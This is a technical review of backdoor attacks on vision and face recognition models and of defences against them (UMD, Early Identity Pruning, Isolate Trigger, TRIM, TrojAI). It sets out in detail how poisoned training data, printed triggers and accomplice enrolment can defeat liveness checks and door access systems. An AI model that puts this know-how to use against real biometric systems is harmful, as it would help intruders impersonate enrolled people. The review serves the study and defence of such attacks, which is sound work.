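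With this mapping, five targets at a poisoning rate of 0.2% reached 73.0% instead of 50.7%. The average gain across poisoning rates and numbers of targets was 6.7 points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. The gain was smaller when every class had its own target, since there was nothing left to group. Grouping also mattered more than the choice of targets in a separate test on CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, where random groups lowered the result by 23.8 points and random targets by only 0.8. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a point.

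The new mapping did better than the old one in 58 of 72 tests under the six defences, at poisoning rates of 0.2% to 0.6%. With either mapping, ABL cut the attack's success rate to below 4% when 0.2% of the data was poisoned. An attacker who poisons very little data to avoid notice may therefore become vulnerable to a defence that fails when 5% is poisoned.

The mapping algorithm also chooses whom each attacker is recognised as, so an attacker who wants to pass as the finance director may be assigned someone else. Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest fixing the required pairs first and letting the algorithm fill in the rest, but they leave a fuller study to future work.

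### A detector that expects many targets

The six defences don't include *UMD*, which Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) had designed for this kind of attack three years earlier. *UMD* reconstructs a trigger for each pair of source and target classes, rather than for each target, and checks whether a trigger recovered for one pair also works for another. If the pattern that makes the model label cats as trucks also makes it label ships as dogs, both pairs probably belong to the same backdoor.

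UMD collects the pairs whose triggers transfer well and excludes them when it calculates the normal trigger size. In the ten-identity example, excluding the five backdoored masks gives a median of 55 and a median absolute deviation of 2. The middle backdoored mask, with a size of 14, is then 41 / (1.4826 × 2) = 13.8 scaled deviations below that median. UMD uses the reciprocals of the sizes, but the principle is the same.

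On CIFAR-10, UMD detected 85% to 95% of the models with several targets and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. Neural Cleanse detected 20% to 30% and flagged four of the ten clean models, so it flagged clean models at a higher rate than backdoored ones. Xiang and colleagues also report that a simple extension of UMD easily detects attacks in which each target has its own trigger.

The amount of computation would be a problem for face recognition. UMD has to compare every ordered pair of classes with every other, which takes 8,010 comparisons for ten classes but about 2.7 trillion for 1,283 people.

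### What extra triggers and targets cost

Each additional trigger leaves less poisoned data for the others. *LaserGuider* (2024), an attack on traffic sign recognition, used red and green laser light of the same shape as two triggers for one target. When a single colour was used at a 5% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time with red and 93.2% with green. When the two colours shared the same 5%, the rates fell to 85.6% and 89.2%. The loss was modest, but with only two triggers, each colour still had half of the poisoned data.

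With ten triggers, one target and a poisoning rate of 2%, M-to-N still had about 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures per trigger. Face datasets can be far smaller. The PubFig experiment with makeup had at most 446 poisoned photographs at a poisoning rate of 10%, so fifty triggers would have about nine each. An attacker could use fewer triggers, or poison more data at a greater risk of discovery.

One-to-N does not need different patterns, but the network must distinguish finer steps in intensity as targets are added. In *LaserGuider*, models trained on one colour responded to the other at most 5% of the time, so colours may be easier to distinguish than intensities. The three-target version of Xue and colleagues' colour-channel attack also relies on colour.

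Extra triggers also give a defender more chances to detect the backdoor. If an inspection has a 10% chance of finding each trigger, independently of the others, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one of ten triggers and a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of fifty. A buyer can reject the model after finding one trigger, but someone who wants to repair and keep it has to disable them all, so extra triggers help the attacker mainly against repair.

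### What researchers have tried on faces

Hou and colleagues begin with an example about office doors, but their experiments include no faces. The experiments by Wang, Tian and colleagues don't include any either. M-to-N also doesn't fit the office-door scenario well, because its trigger, like A4O's, is an edit to a digital file and can't be worn by a person at a door.

All-to-X would work with a worn trigger in principle, but it relies on the model recognising the wearer first. An outsider's face has no assigned target, so the model would probably output the target assigned to the enrolled person the outsider most resembles. The attacker would have to find out which target that is by testing.

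Other designs can put several backdoors in one face recognition model or let the attacker choose any victim. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi and Nitzan, 2023) edits the last weight matrix of an open-set model so that it fails on particular people, whose own faces act as the triggers. Making ten celebrities unrecognisable in one model lowered the success rate for each by at most 1.01%. Several attackers could install such backdoors without knowing about one another. Each attacker needs access to the weights and must choose the people in advance.

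*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo et al., 2021) describes a model that compares two photographs and is trained to report a match whenever one shows the attacker. The attacker can therefore claim to be any enrolled person, without a separate trigger for each. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports a success rate above 90% at a poisoning rate of 1%, with 94% accuracy on clean data. The attacker has to design and train the model, and anyone who uses it to compare the attacker's face with those of several enrolled people could discover the backdoor.

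## Whether the attacks work on complete face recognition systems

In most of the earlier experiments, the model received a photograph already cropped to the face and chose a name from a fixed list. The tests of worn objects, of the smiles and filters that Sarkar and colleagues studied, and of MakeupAttack all worked this way. A door camera's system also has to find the face, straighten it and check that it belongs to a live person. It then compares feature vectors instead of choosing a name. Any of these steps could destroy a trigger, and several use a trained network that could have its own backdoor.

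Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built 20 complete systems from two face detectors, two liveness checkers and five feature extractors. They tested 15 attack scenarios, with at most one backdoored network at a time. Their paper, *SoK*, is named for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey, but it also includes new experiments. The figures below come from the January 2026 revision.

| Stage | What it does | What a backdoor could do there | What can go wrong for a trigger |
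|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds each face and marks five landmarks on it | Report a face that isn't there, or misplace the landmarks | It hides the face from the detector |
| Alignment | Turns and scales the face so that the eyes are at fixed points | Nothing, because this is a fixed calculation | It gets distorted or loses detail |
| Liveness check | Rejects printed photographs and screens | Accept them when the trigger is present | It makes a live face look fake |
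| Feature extraction | Turns the face into a vector | Give everyone with the trigger a similar vector | The network ignores it |
| Matching | Compares the vector with the enrolled one, called the template | Nothing if the comparison is a fixed formula | The vectors are not close enough |

The change of scale may weaken small marks most. The extractors in these systems take 112 × 112 pixel images, in which the smallest eyebrow marks in BHF2 would cover about 20 pixels.

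### Closed-set attacks in an open-set system

Open-set systems make two kinds of mistake. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so researchers usually fix the FMR and report the FNMR at that rate. For triggered photographs, the FNMR measures how often the trigger fails to produce the match the attacker wants.

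In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) used conventional methods to plant backdoors in classifiers trained to recognise 5 to 100 people. They then used the networks' feature vectors to compare faces of other people. The table gives the FNMR on the LFW dataset at an FMR of 0.1% for networks trained on 100 people, with digital sunglasses as the trigger.

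| Network | FNMR without the trigger | FNMR with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 57.5% | 81.1% |
| ArcFace | 59.1% | 29.5% |
| MagFace | 77.3% | 93.1% |
| QMagFace | 75.6% | 92.7% |

The researchers conclude that closed-set attacks perform poorly in open-set recognition. The trigger failed most of the time in three of the four networks, but in ArcFace it worked more reliably than ordinary recognition. With a hat as the trigger and 25 people in training, ArcFace's FNMR was only 10.2% for triggered photographs but 66.7% for clean ones. The backdoor worked, but no customer would accept a system with such a high error rate on clean photographs.

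Much of the damage to ordinary recognition probably comes from training on so few people. In the sunglasses experiment, ArcFace's FNMR on clean photographs was 97.5% after training on five people and 59.1% after training on 100. Even a network that can tell 100 people apart may be unable to distinguish people it was not trained on.

Voth and colleagues introduced the Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss to plant a backdoor without this damage. The method first appeared in Dane's bachelor's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2023). Dane explains that one part of the loss preserves normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, and the other trains the malicious behaviour when it is present. Dane calls the attack highly effective on open-set systems, but it requires control of the training loss.

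### Poisoning an extractor that learns from thousands of people

Le Roux and colleagues found that an attacker can manage without changing the loss. Their extractors learned from thousands of people with large-margin losses, which are common in open-set recognition. During training, each person has a reference direction in feature space. ArcFace, which is also the name of one such loss, measures the angle θ between a photograph's vector and the right person's direction. It then replaces the usual score, cos θ, with

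cos(θ + m)

The margin *m* lowers the correct person's score during training, so the network must learn to group each person's photographs more tightly. If an attacker adds a trigger to many people's photographs and labels them all as one person, the network learns to group those photographs together too. The developer discards the reference directions after training, but the extractor still maps faces with the trigger to the same region of feature space.

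No employee's ordinary template is likely to lie in that region, so the attacker needs an accomplice who is entitled to enrol and wears the trigger while enrolling. Anyone who wears the same trigger later will match the accomplice's template. This is an all-to-one attack, but the target is a template created after training.

With wrong labels and a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was at or near 100% for all five extractor designs, and ordinary recognition barely changed. For one design, MobileFaceNet, a small patch still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, but at most 4.2% of the time at 0.01%. Training used batches of 1,024 photographs, so a poisoned photograph appeared about once every two batches at 0.05% and once every ten at 0.01%. The researchers think that at the lower rate the network forgets the trigger between poisoned batches.

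These results suggest that the small number of training identities, rather than data poisoning itself, caused many of the problems in the experiments by Voth and colleagues. The two studies used different networks and triggers, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### One face that matches everybody

An attacker without an accomplice would want a trigger that matches people who enrolled normally. Le Roux and colleagues tried to train such a "Master Face" backdoor into their extractors, but its success rate never exceeded 15.2%. The highest rates came from extractors that had learned ordinary recognition poorly.

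Geometry makes this attack difficult. Suppose the enrolled people's vectors are all at right angles, and a match requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.35. The squares of any vector's cosine similarities with these vectors add up to at most 1. Since 9 × 0.35² is about 1.10, no vector can match more than eight of these people. Real vectors aren't exactly at right angles, but a good extractor spreads different people's vectors widely enough for a similar limit to apply.

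The attack in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* avoids this limit by putting the backdoor in the matching stage. The system calculates the difference between two feature vectors at each position and passes the results to two trained layers, which estimate the probability that the photographs show the same person. The attacker trains those layers to report a match whenever one of the photographs shows the attacker. The researchers left the extractor unchanged.

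Three of the researchers played the attacker, each with ten photographs in the training data. For the tests, they took three new photographs of each attacker with different cameras, lighting and poses, and compared them with photographs of 5,749 people from LFW, none of whom had appeared in training. The table gives the range of success rates.

| Poisoned training pairs | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
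|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% |
| 3% | 85–98% | 99% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack was less successful than *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports. Its success rate passed 90% only on a dataset of video frames and with three attempts, where clean accuracy was about 86%. On LFW, clean accuracy was 94.5% without the backdoor and between 93.1% and 94.4% with it.

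This trigger should pass the other stages easily because it is a live, uncovered face, and the attack needs no accomplice. The lowest success rates for one attacker came from a photograph taken from the side, which the researchers attribute to the mostly frontal training photographs. The attack works only if the customer uses a trained network for matching, because a system that compares vectors by cosine similarity has no trained matching layers to corrupt.

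### False faces and misplaced landmarks

A backdoor in the detector acts before the system tries to recognise a face. Le Roux and colleagues adapted two such attacks from earlier work. In a face generation attack, the training pictures contain a patterned square annotated as a face, so the detector learns to report a face wherever the square appears. In a landmark shift attack, the trigger lies on a real face, and the attacker replaces the correct landmarks with ones rotated by 30 degrees. The aligner then rotates the face incorrectly and passes a tilted picture to networks trained on upright ones.

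Tested alone, the detectors reported a false face for 77% to 99% of the triggers. The landmark attack worked on 87% to 99.6% of faces, except in one model that failed to learn it. The backdoored detectors still detected ordinary faces about as well as the clean ones.

Neither attack specifies whom the system should recognise. In the face generation attack, the accomplice enrols with the patterned square in view and the attacker later shows the same square. The system then compares the two images of the square and matches them. Rejecting photographs with more than one detected face might prevent this, because the real face would normally be visible too.

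### Getting a photograph past the liveness check

Le Roux and colleagues planted a backdoor in a liveness checker by altering 10% of its training data. They added triggers to pictures of printed or replayed faces and relabelled them as live. When tested on its own, the checker then accepted at least 99.9% of fake faces with the trigger. The triggers included glasses, a small random patch and a wave pattern over the whole face.

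Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, tried to make the poisoned images harder to notice. They used a neural network to embed features from one fake photograph into live photographs, which kept their correct label. The altered pictures still looked like live faces, apart from slight differences around the eyes and mouth. The trained checker was then supposed to accept that fake photograph as live.

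The results depended heavily on the checker and the dataset. The table gives the best results for this method, measured by the average classification error rate (ACER). This is the average of the rate at which fake faces are accepted as live and the rate at which live faces are rejected.

| Dataset and checker | Injection rate | ACER before | ACER after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
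| SiW, STDN | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43.3% |

In the first row, the ACER rose by half, although Iwamatsu and colleagues say that it hardly changed. Their second example supports the claim that the attack is hard to notice from the error rate. But an attacker would have to supply most of the affected data in two of these tests and half in the other. The backdoor also works only with the chosen photograph, so it gives the attacker less freedom than a trigger that works on any fake.

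After passing the liveness check, an impersonator must still match an enrolled person's template. The simplest way is to hold up a photograph of that person. A clean extractor should recognise the person in the photograph, so this attack needs neither an accomplice at enrolment nor a second backdoor.

### What survives the whole pipeline

For complete systems, Le Roux and colleagues measured the survival rate, which is

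share of faces detected × share accepted as live × share of pairs matched

Each pair shows two different people with the same trigger. The benchmark contains 4,096 photographs of 256 people, and half of the photographs are live and half fake. The researchers used the fake ones to test backdoors in the liveness checker and the live ones for the other tests. The table shows selected results for one system, with a MobileNetV1 detector, an AENet liveness checker and a MobileFaceNet extractor.

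| Where the backdoor is | Trigger | Accepted as live | Pairs matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, false face | Half-transparent square | 58.3% | 99.7% | 58.1% |
| Detector, false face | Square with a wave pattern | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Blue square | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Waves over the face | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
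| Liveness checker | Small patch | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Liveness checker | Glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness checker | Waves over the face | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness checker | Computed patch (TrojanNN) | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Extractor | Small patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Extractor | Mask | 20.4% | 97.9% | 19.7% |
| Extractor | Waves over the face | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |

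The researchers conclude that one backdoor is enough to hijack a system and that no component is safe. The table supports this for some triggers, but several attacks that succeeded almost every time on a single network failed in the complete system. The computed patch fooled the liveness checker in every isolated test but had almost no effect in the complete system, probably because alignment damaged its optimised pattern.

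The liveness checker was the main obstacle for backdoors in the extractor. It accepted only about a fifth of live faces with a small patch or a mask, even though nobody had trained it to detect triggers. It seems to have accepted 96% of live faces without either. The paper labels the 96% as a rejection rate, but the same checker had an error rate of only 2.8% when tested alone, which suggests the label is wrong.

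The survival rate also counts the liveness check only once, but both the accomplice and the attacker have to pass it. If each had a single attempt and the results were independent, the small patch would succeed about 4% of the time instead of 19.8%. The published rate is a better estimate of how often the attack succeeds once the accomplice has enrolled, perhaps after several attempts.

The survival rate may understate how well a backdoor in the liveness checker works. The small patch scored only 1.2% because a clean extractor could still tell apart two people who both had it, but an attacker holding up a photograph of an enrolled person would want the extractor to work normally. The detector found 99.3% of the fake faces with the patch, and the liveness checker accepted 43.3% of those. Such an attack might therefore succeed about 40% of the time, provided the patch doesn't stop the extractor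 from recognising the enrolled person.

### How much of this is due to the backdoor?

The highest survival rates came from wave patterns over the whole face, and these patterns confuse even clean networks. When the backdoor was in the liveness checker, the clean extractor still matched 89.6% of pairs of different people with the waves. When the backdoor was in the extractor, the clean liveness checker still accepted 79.4% of faces with them. The detector, which was clean in both cases, found 94.2%. Multiplying these figures gives

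0.942 × 0.794 × 0.896 ≈ 0.67

A system with no backdoor might therefore have a survival rate of about 67%, compared with 71.3% for one with a backdoored extractor. This is only an estimate, because the 89.6% comes from fake faces and the other two figures from live ones. Le Roux and colleagues don't report testing the waves on this system without a backdoor, which would have shown how much the backdoor contributes.

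The small patch gives clearer evidence. When two different people both had it, a clean extractor matched them 2.9% of the time and a backdoored one 97.8% of the time. The landmark attack's effect also seems real. A blue square covers little of the face, yet it made 83.3% of pairs match after the detector had misplaced the landmarks, probably because the clean extractor could not distinguish people whose faces were at an unfamiliar angle.

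Some systems also check whether a photograph is good enough for recognition. In a preliminary test, Le Roux and colleagues added such a check before the liveness checker, and it accepted 90.3% of faces with the small patch. The survival rate rose from 19.8% to 51.3%, although an extra filter should not help the attacker. The liveness checker's acceptance rate rose from 20.5% to 59.4%, but rejecting a tenth of the photographs beforehand could have raised it to at most about 23%. Something else must have differed between the two experiments, so they don't show how a quality check affects the attack.

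### Printed patterns and sticky notes

An attacker can hold up a printed square to a door camera, which makes it a more practical trigger than a faint wave pattern that would have to cover the whole face. Le Roux and colleagues printed their detector triggers and showed them to a webcam. The face generation attack had a survival rate above 95% when the accomplice and the attacker used the same pattern. The landmark attack was less reliable because the detector kept switching between correct and shifted landmarks. The researchers did not calculate a survival rate for it.

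They also trained an extractor to respond to a beige sticky note held in the hand. The attack succeeded every time in digital tests. They then photographed ten people over two days and ran the pictures through a complete system. The survival rate was about 70% for pairs of photographs taken on the same day but only about 20% for pairs taken on different days, which the researchers attribute to changes in conditions such as lighting.

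The lower figure is more relevant because an accomplice would often enrol days or weeks before the attacker arrives. The note also stopped working if the hand covered two or more of its sides or if someone drew a large circle on it.

### FIBA: an attack through enrolment alone

If the accomplice has to enrol with a trigger anyway, the attacker may not need to tamper with training. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe such an attack in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* and call it the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA). It does not implant any behaviour in a model, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. Le Roux and colleagues class it as an adversarial example used at enrolment.

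FIBA exploits the extractor's dependence on a small part of the face. Chen and colleagues covered different areas of people's faces and found that hiding the eyes and nose made the vectors of different people much more alike, while hiding the mouth or cheeks had less effect. They therefore cover the important area with a patch *p*, whose pattern they compute to increase the average of

cos(f(x + p), f(v + p))

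Here *f* is the extractor, *v* is the accomplice's face and *x* is any face from a collection of others. The plus sign means the patch replaces the part of the face beneath it. Other training terms discourage abrupt colour changes and visible edges. An ordinary adversarial patch would have to make the attacker resemble the accomplice's uncovered face. Matching the two faces is easier in FIBA because both people wear the patch, which hides much of what distinguishes them.

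The researchers computed patches with one extractor and tested them on that extractor and five others. The patches also worked on the other five, but how well depended on the photographs used to compute them. With photographs from CelebA-HQ, at least 92% of attempts on the other five succeeded. With photographs from LFW, the success rate ranged from 52% to 86%. Without the patch, at most 1.5% of attempts produced a false match.

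Chen and colleagues also tested FIBA on five commercial face recognition services and three devices, from SenseTime, Hikvision and MoreDian, and reached success rates of up to 100%, including on devices with liveness checks. In the complete system in the table above, Le Roux and colleagues measured a survival rate of only 23.6% for FIBA, because the liveness checker rejected about three quarters of the masked faces. This is still slightly higher than the 19.8% for the small patch with a backdoored extractor. Tampering with training therefore made the trigger much less conspicuous but did not make the attack more successful.

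The product tests concern a weakness in clean models. None of these studies documents a training backdoor in a face recognition system that is in use.

### Countermeasures for complete systems

For extractors, Le Roux and colleagues recommend large training sets with many people and a limit on the number of photographs per person. The attack failed when poisoned photographs became too rare, and a limit prevents an attacker from putting thousands of them under one name. For liveness checkers, they suggest existing defences for classifiers, since liveness checkers also choose between fixed labels.

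They also propose a new defence, Early Identity Pruning, for a developer who trains an extractor on data that may contain poison. A trigger is easier to learn than a face, so the network should recognise the poisoned identity unusually early. After every 500 training batches, the developer removes the person whom the network recognises most accurately, stopping after ten removals. (The published pseudocode selects the lowest accuracy, apparently by mistake.) In tests on five extractor designs, attack success fell to zero by batch 3,000. The defence also removed nine people whose images were not poisoned, which made little difference in a dataset of thousands of people.

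Early Identity Pruning relies on the network learning to recognise everyone from scratch. In the main attack experiments, the researchers instead fine-tuned clean extractors on poisoned data. Such an extractor may already recognise ordinary people well, so the poisoned identity might not stand out. An attacker could also spread the poison over more than ten identities.

A customer who buys a finished extractor can't use this method. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification* (2024) describes an approach for open-set models. Le Roux and colleagues think it would also work against all-to-one attacks, but they haven't tested this, and they point out that it requires running several networks, at least one of them known to be clean. Unnervik (2024) notes that researchers working on backdoor detection have given open-set recognition little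 or no attention.

Supervised enrolment would block many of these attacks without any analysis of the model. In a survey by Chen and colleagues, face recognition users said they were rarely supervised while enrolling. A guard who checks that nobody is wearing a mask or holding a pattern can stop the accomplice from registering the trigger, whether or not the system has a backdoor. The guard can't stop the Master Key attack, which needs no accomplice, or a fake photograph shown to a backdoored liveness checker. Smiles and makeup would also be harder to exclude than a sticky note, but Le Roux and colleagues used neither as a trigger.

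## Defences built for varied and multiple triggers

Newer defences try not to assume that a backdoor has one small, fixed trigger. Some search the model for triggers of any size or number, while others test each incoming photograph piece by piece.

### Isolate Trigger: pushing a face away from its own name

When Neural Cleanse searches a face model for a change that turns everyone into Hugh Jackman, it tends to draw Hugh Jackman's face instead of the trigger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, built a defence around this problem. (They are not the team behind MakeupAttack, whose first author is also called Sun.)

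In a stage the researchers call Steps, the defender computes a change that would make a photograph look more like the person in it, then applies the opposite change, repeating this until the model gives a different name. The defender records that name and the number of rounds. If the model has a backdoor, photographs should change label in fewer rounds and often be labelled as the target. Because the search doesn't aim at any particular name, each photograph needs only one search, however many people the model can recognise. On a model of 83 celebrities, Steps took 0.53 seconds per photograph, while Neural Cleanse took about 250.

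The pattern that Steps finds still contains some facial features. To filter them out, the defender trains a second model *fₛ* on clean photographs and makes slightly altered copies *xᵢ* of each photograph *x*. The defender then calculates

Eᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ − ‖fₛ(x) − fₛ(xᵢ)‖

where *f* is the suspect model. Altering a real facial feature should affect both models, while altering a place where the trigger can sit should mainly affect the suspect one. The defender keeps the places where the value falls between two thresholds, on the theory that facial features lie above that range and noise below it, and repeats the search there. This stage takes 541 seconds per photograph, so the defender uses it only on labels that Steps has flagged. The last stage is the same repair as in Neural Cleanse, retraining with the recovered trigger.

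The thresholds are based on the theory that a model responds most strongly to what it has trained on longest. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker adds the backdoor by brief fine-tuning after a long period of normal training. But if an attacker poisons the dataset before training starts, the model sees the trigger alongside the faces from the first pass, and the ranking might be different.

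### A smile that Isolate Trigger found

The researchers tested six kinds of attack on digits, traffic signs and faces. The face model was a VGG16 network trained on 11,070 photographs from PubFig, and they gave it two backdoors designed to evade earlier defences. CASSOCK laid a coloured square over the face, so that the trigger overlapped with real features. HCB used a smile as the trigger. The table gives the share of backdoored labels that each defence found, with the share of all labels it classified correctly in brackets.

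| Defence | Square over the face | Smile |
|---|---|---|
| GangSweep | 56% (94%) | 62% (97%) |
| Neural Cleanse, improved version | 95% (95%) | 72% (95%) |
| MESA | 50% (61%) | 60% (54%) |
| Steps alone | 98% (99%) | 99% (99%) |
| Isolate Trigger | 99% (99%) | 99% (99%) |

The figures in brackets are less impressive than they look, because in a model with 83 labels and one target, a defence that never flagged anything would classify 98.8% of the labels correctly. Neural Cleanse also did well against the square, which counts against the argument that such attacks get past it. The smile is more interesting because Neural Cleanse identified the wrong person when Sarkar and colleagues tried it on a smile backdoor. Sun and colleagues don't say how many models each percentage is based on, so it's hard to tell how reliable the gap between 72% and 99% is.

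Their smile backdoor is also odd because it worked every time, yet the model identified 99.86% of clean test photographs correctly, about four mistakes in 2,768. Celebrities smile in many photographs, and a model that treated every smile as the trigger would have misidentified most of those people. Either the clean test left out smiling faces or the backdoor needed something more than a smile. In HCB's original design, the trigger is an object such as sunglasses, and it works only when the wearer also smiles.

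Repair cut the success rate of the smile trigger from 100% to 1.8% and that of the square trigger to 0.2%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Reconstructing the trigger precisely may explain only part of this drop, because Sun and colleagues mention that when the defender knows the target, retraining with random images in place of the trigger already brings attack success below 30%.

Isolate Trigger was also tested on a face model with four triggers: coloured squares, a checkerboard, a wave pattern and a smile. Each trigger had its own target class, and all four also sent images from a few classes to a fifth target. The defence found 89% of the backdoored labels, and after repair each trigger worked less than 3% of the time. This is the best evidence so far that a defence can handle several facial and non-facial triggers in the same model, though it comes from a single combination of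 triggers.

Sun and colleagues argue that attackers can't escape Isolate Trigger, because every backdoor needs a trigger and the method searches only for triggers. But all six attacks predate the method, so none was designed to evade it. FIDA, the eyebrow attack on encoders, shows that an attacker can target a known defence by adding one loss term. An attacker who controls training could try something similar against Isolate Trigger, for example by penalising the model when photographs pushed away from their own label move towards the target label.

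Isolate Trigger also finds triggers in clean models. In a PubFig model without a backdoor, it constructed a pattern that made the model output one celebrity's name 90% of the time. The researchers present this as a benefit because the defender can repair that weakness too, as they did in their test. The method is much less useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the seller planted a backdoor, because it can also find a working trigger in a clean model.

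### TRIM: painting out one region at a time

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a defence for people who rent a recognition service and see only its answers. TRIM checks each photograph as it arrives, and needs neither clean images nor access to the model's weights or training data.

TRIM first divides the picture into regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose program that outlines objects and parts of objects. It then replaces one region at a time with plausible content and runs the model on each edited picture. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks that region as suspicious. It combines all suspicious regions into one mask, replaces them together in the original picture, and uses the model's prediction for the result.

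Painting out the main subject of a picture would change the model's prediction even without a trigger. TRIM therefore skips any region larger than a quarter of the image. It also stores the feature vectors of regions it has already tested, to avoid retesting familiar backgrounds and known triggers.

The tests used ResNet-50 models with a poisoning rate of 10%. "Distributed" triggers have several scattered parts, and "input-aware" triggers use a different computed pattern for every picture. VSSC is a semantic attack whose visible triggers are meant to fit the scene and differ from picture to picture.

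| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before and after | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch (CIFAR-10) | 97.17% | 3.30% | 91.3%, 87.2% | Not given |
| Two triggers (CIFAR-10) | 91.56% | 3.45% | 89.7%, 84.1% | 5.2% |
| Distributed (CIFAR-10) | 88.21% | 2.03% | 86.5%, 84.6% | 2.9% |
| Input-aware (CIFAR-10) | 98.12% | 16.34% | 90.6%, 86.0% | 5.1% |
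| VSSC (ImageNet-10) | 91.61% | 5.13% | 84.2%, 78.7% | 6.2% |

TRIM's result on semantic triggers is encouraging for defending against worn objects, which also have a natural meaning and a clear outline. The three other defences in the comparison let the same attack succeed between 36% and 59% of the time. Input-aware triggers were the hardest for TRIM to stop, and roughly one attempt in six still worked. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that patterns which never repeat are difficult to isolate as a region and don't match anything in TRIM's memory. Makeup that adapts to each face also produces patterns that don't repeat.

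The lower accuracy on clean pictures and the processing time would both matter in a system that controls a door. Clean accuracy fell by two to six points, and a false positive rate of 6.2% means about 62 false alarms per 1,000 legitimate visitors, slightly more than the vision-language models raised when they searched photographs for trigger makeup. The researchers report about seven seconds of processing for each larger picture when a diffusion model fills the gaps. That looks optimistic, since they also report 5.87 seconds for a single reconstruction and about 50 regions per picture. Lighter software reduces each reconstruction to 0.02 seconds but fills the gaps less convincingly.

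### Two triggers at once

Testing one region at a time works well against a backdoor that needs all its triggers together, because painting out any one of them breaks the combination. It can miss interchangeable triggers, because the one left in the picture may be enough to activate the backdoor. Suppose the correct person's score is 5 points above the target's, and each of two triggers adds 6 points to the target's score. With both in the picture, the target leads by 7. If TRIM paints out either trigger, the target still leads by 1, so the answer stays the same and neither region looks suspicious.

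Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a version of this problem. When one trigger dominates, removing a weaker one changes nothing, so TRIM can miss the weaker one. To address this, TRIM records the dominant trigger in its memory so that it can focus on what remains in later pictures. They concede that TRIM is still limited when a picture is unlike any before it and its triggers individually make no difference, and that the result for two triggers may not hold for other combinations.

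The paper also describes the procedure in two ways. In the main text, TRIM removes every suspicious region at once, while an appendix says that in realistic use it removes only the first trigger it finds, to save time. This shortcut would help an attacker who wore two triggers for the same target.

### When the trigger is the whole face

TRIM's limit of a quarter of the image is too small for the largest facial triggers. The FaceApp filters in the experiments by Sarkar and colleagues changed at least 78% of the image. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, because painting out a whole face replaces the person, and the model's answer would then change whether or not there was a trigger.

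The published tests don't cover this case. Their "large" triggers measure 7 × 7 pixels, at most about 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy list the blended trigger among the 3 × 3 pixel triggers, although in other studies it covered the whole image. In an experiment on ImageNet-10, a looser setting that let TRIM process more regions cut clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and left more attacks working.

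A defence might be able to remove smaller facial triggers. A segmentation program could outline the mouth or an eyebrow, and painting it out would remove a smile or a thickened brow. But a face recognition model uses those same regions to identify people. Painting out the eyes, which mattered especially in the FIBA experiments, could also change the model's output for someone without a trigger. If the trigger is makeup across the lips, skin and eyelids, removing one part may not be enough, because the lipstick and the eye shadow might each activate the backdoor alone.

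A region-based test could still help if the defender compared two edits of the same region. Replacing a smiling mouth with the same person's neutral mouth should preserve the identity, whereas replacing it with a stranger's mouth may not. This would need a generator that changes the expression but preserves the person, while TRIM uses a general one that fills the gap with plausible content.

### What the TrojAI programme found

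Isolate Trigger and TRIM were each tested on backdoored models trained by the same people who designed the defence, which weakens both tests. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, organised something closer to an independent test in its TrojAI programme. Several teams built backdoor detectors, and a separate group evaluated them in repeated rounds on models kept hidden from the teams. The results went on a public leaderboard.

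*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it on any images. It is fast and did best on small models when the defender had other models for reference, but on large models the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, the approach used by Neural Cleanse and its successors, needs far more computing. The report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

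The evaluators had deliberately made the triggers more varied. Some image models contained up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class. Other triggers worked only in one colour or one position. A few were filters that changed the whole picture, such as a sepia tone. Reese and colleagues note that these filters do not fit the common assumption among inversion methods that a trigger is a compact patch.

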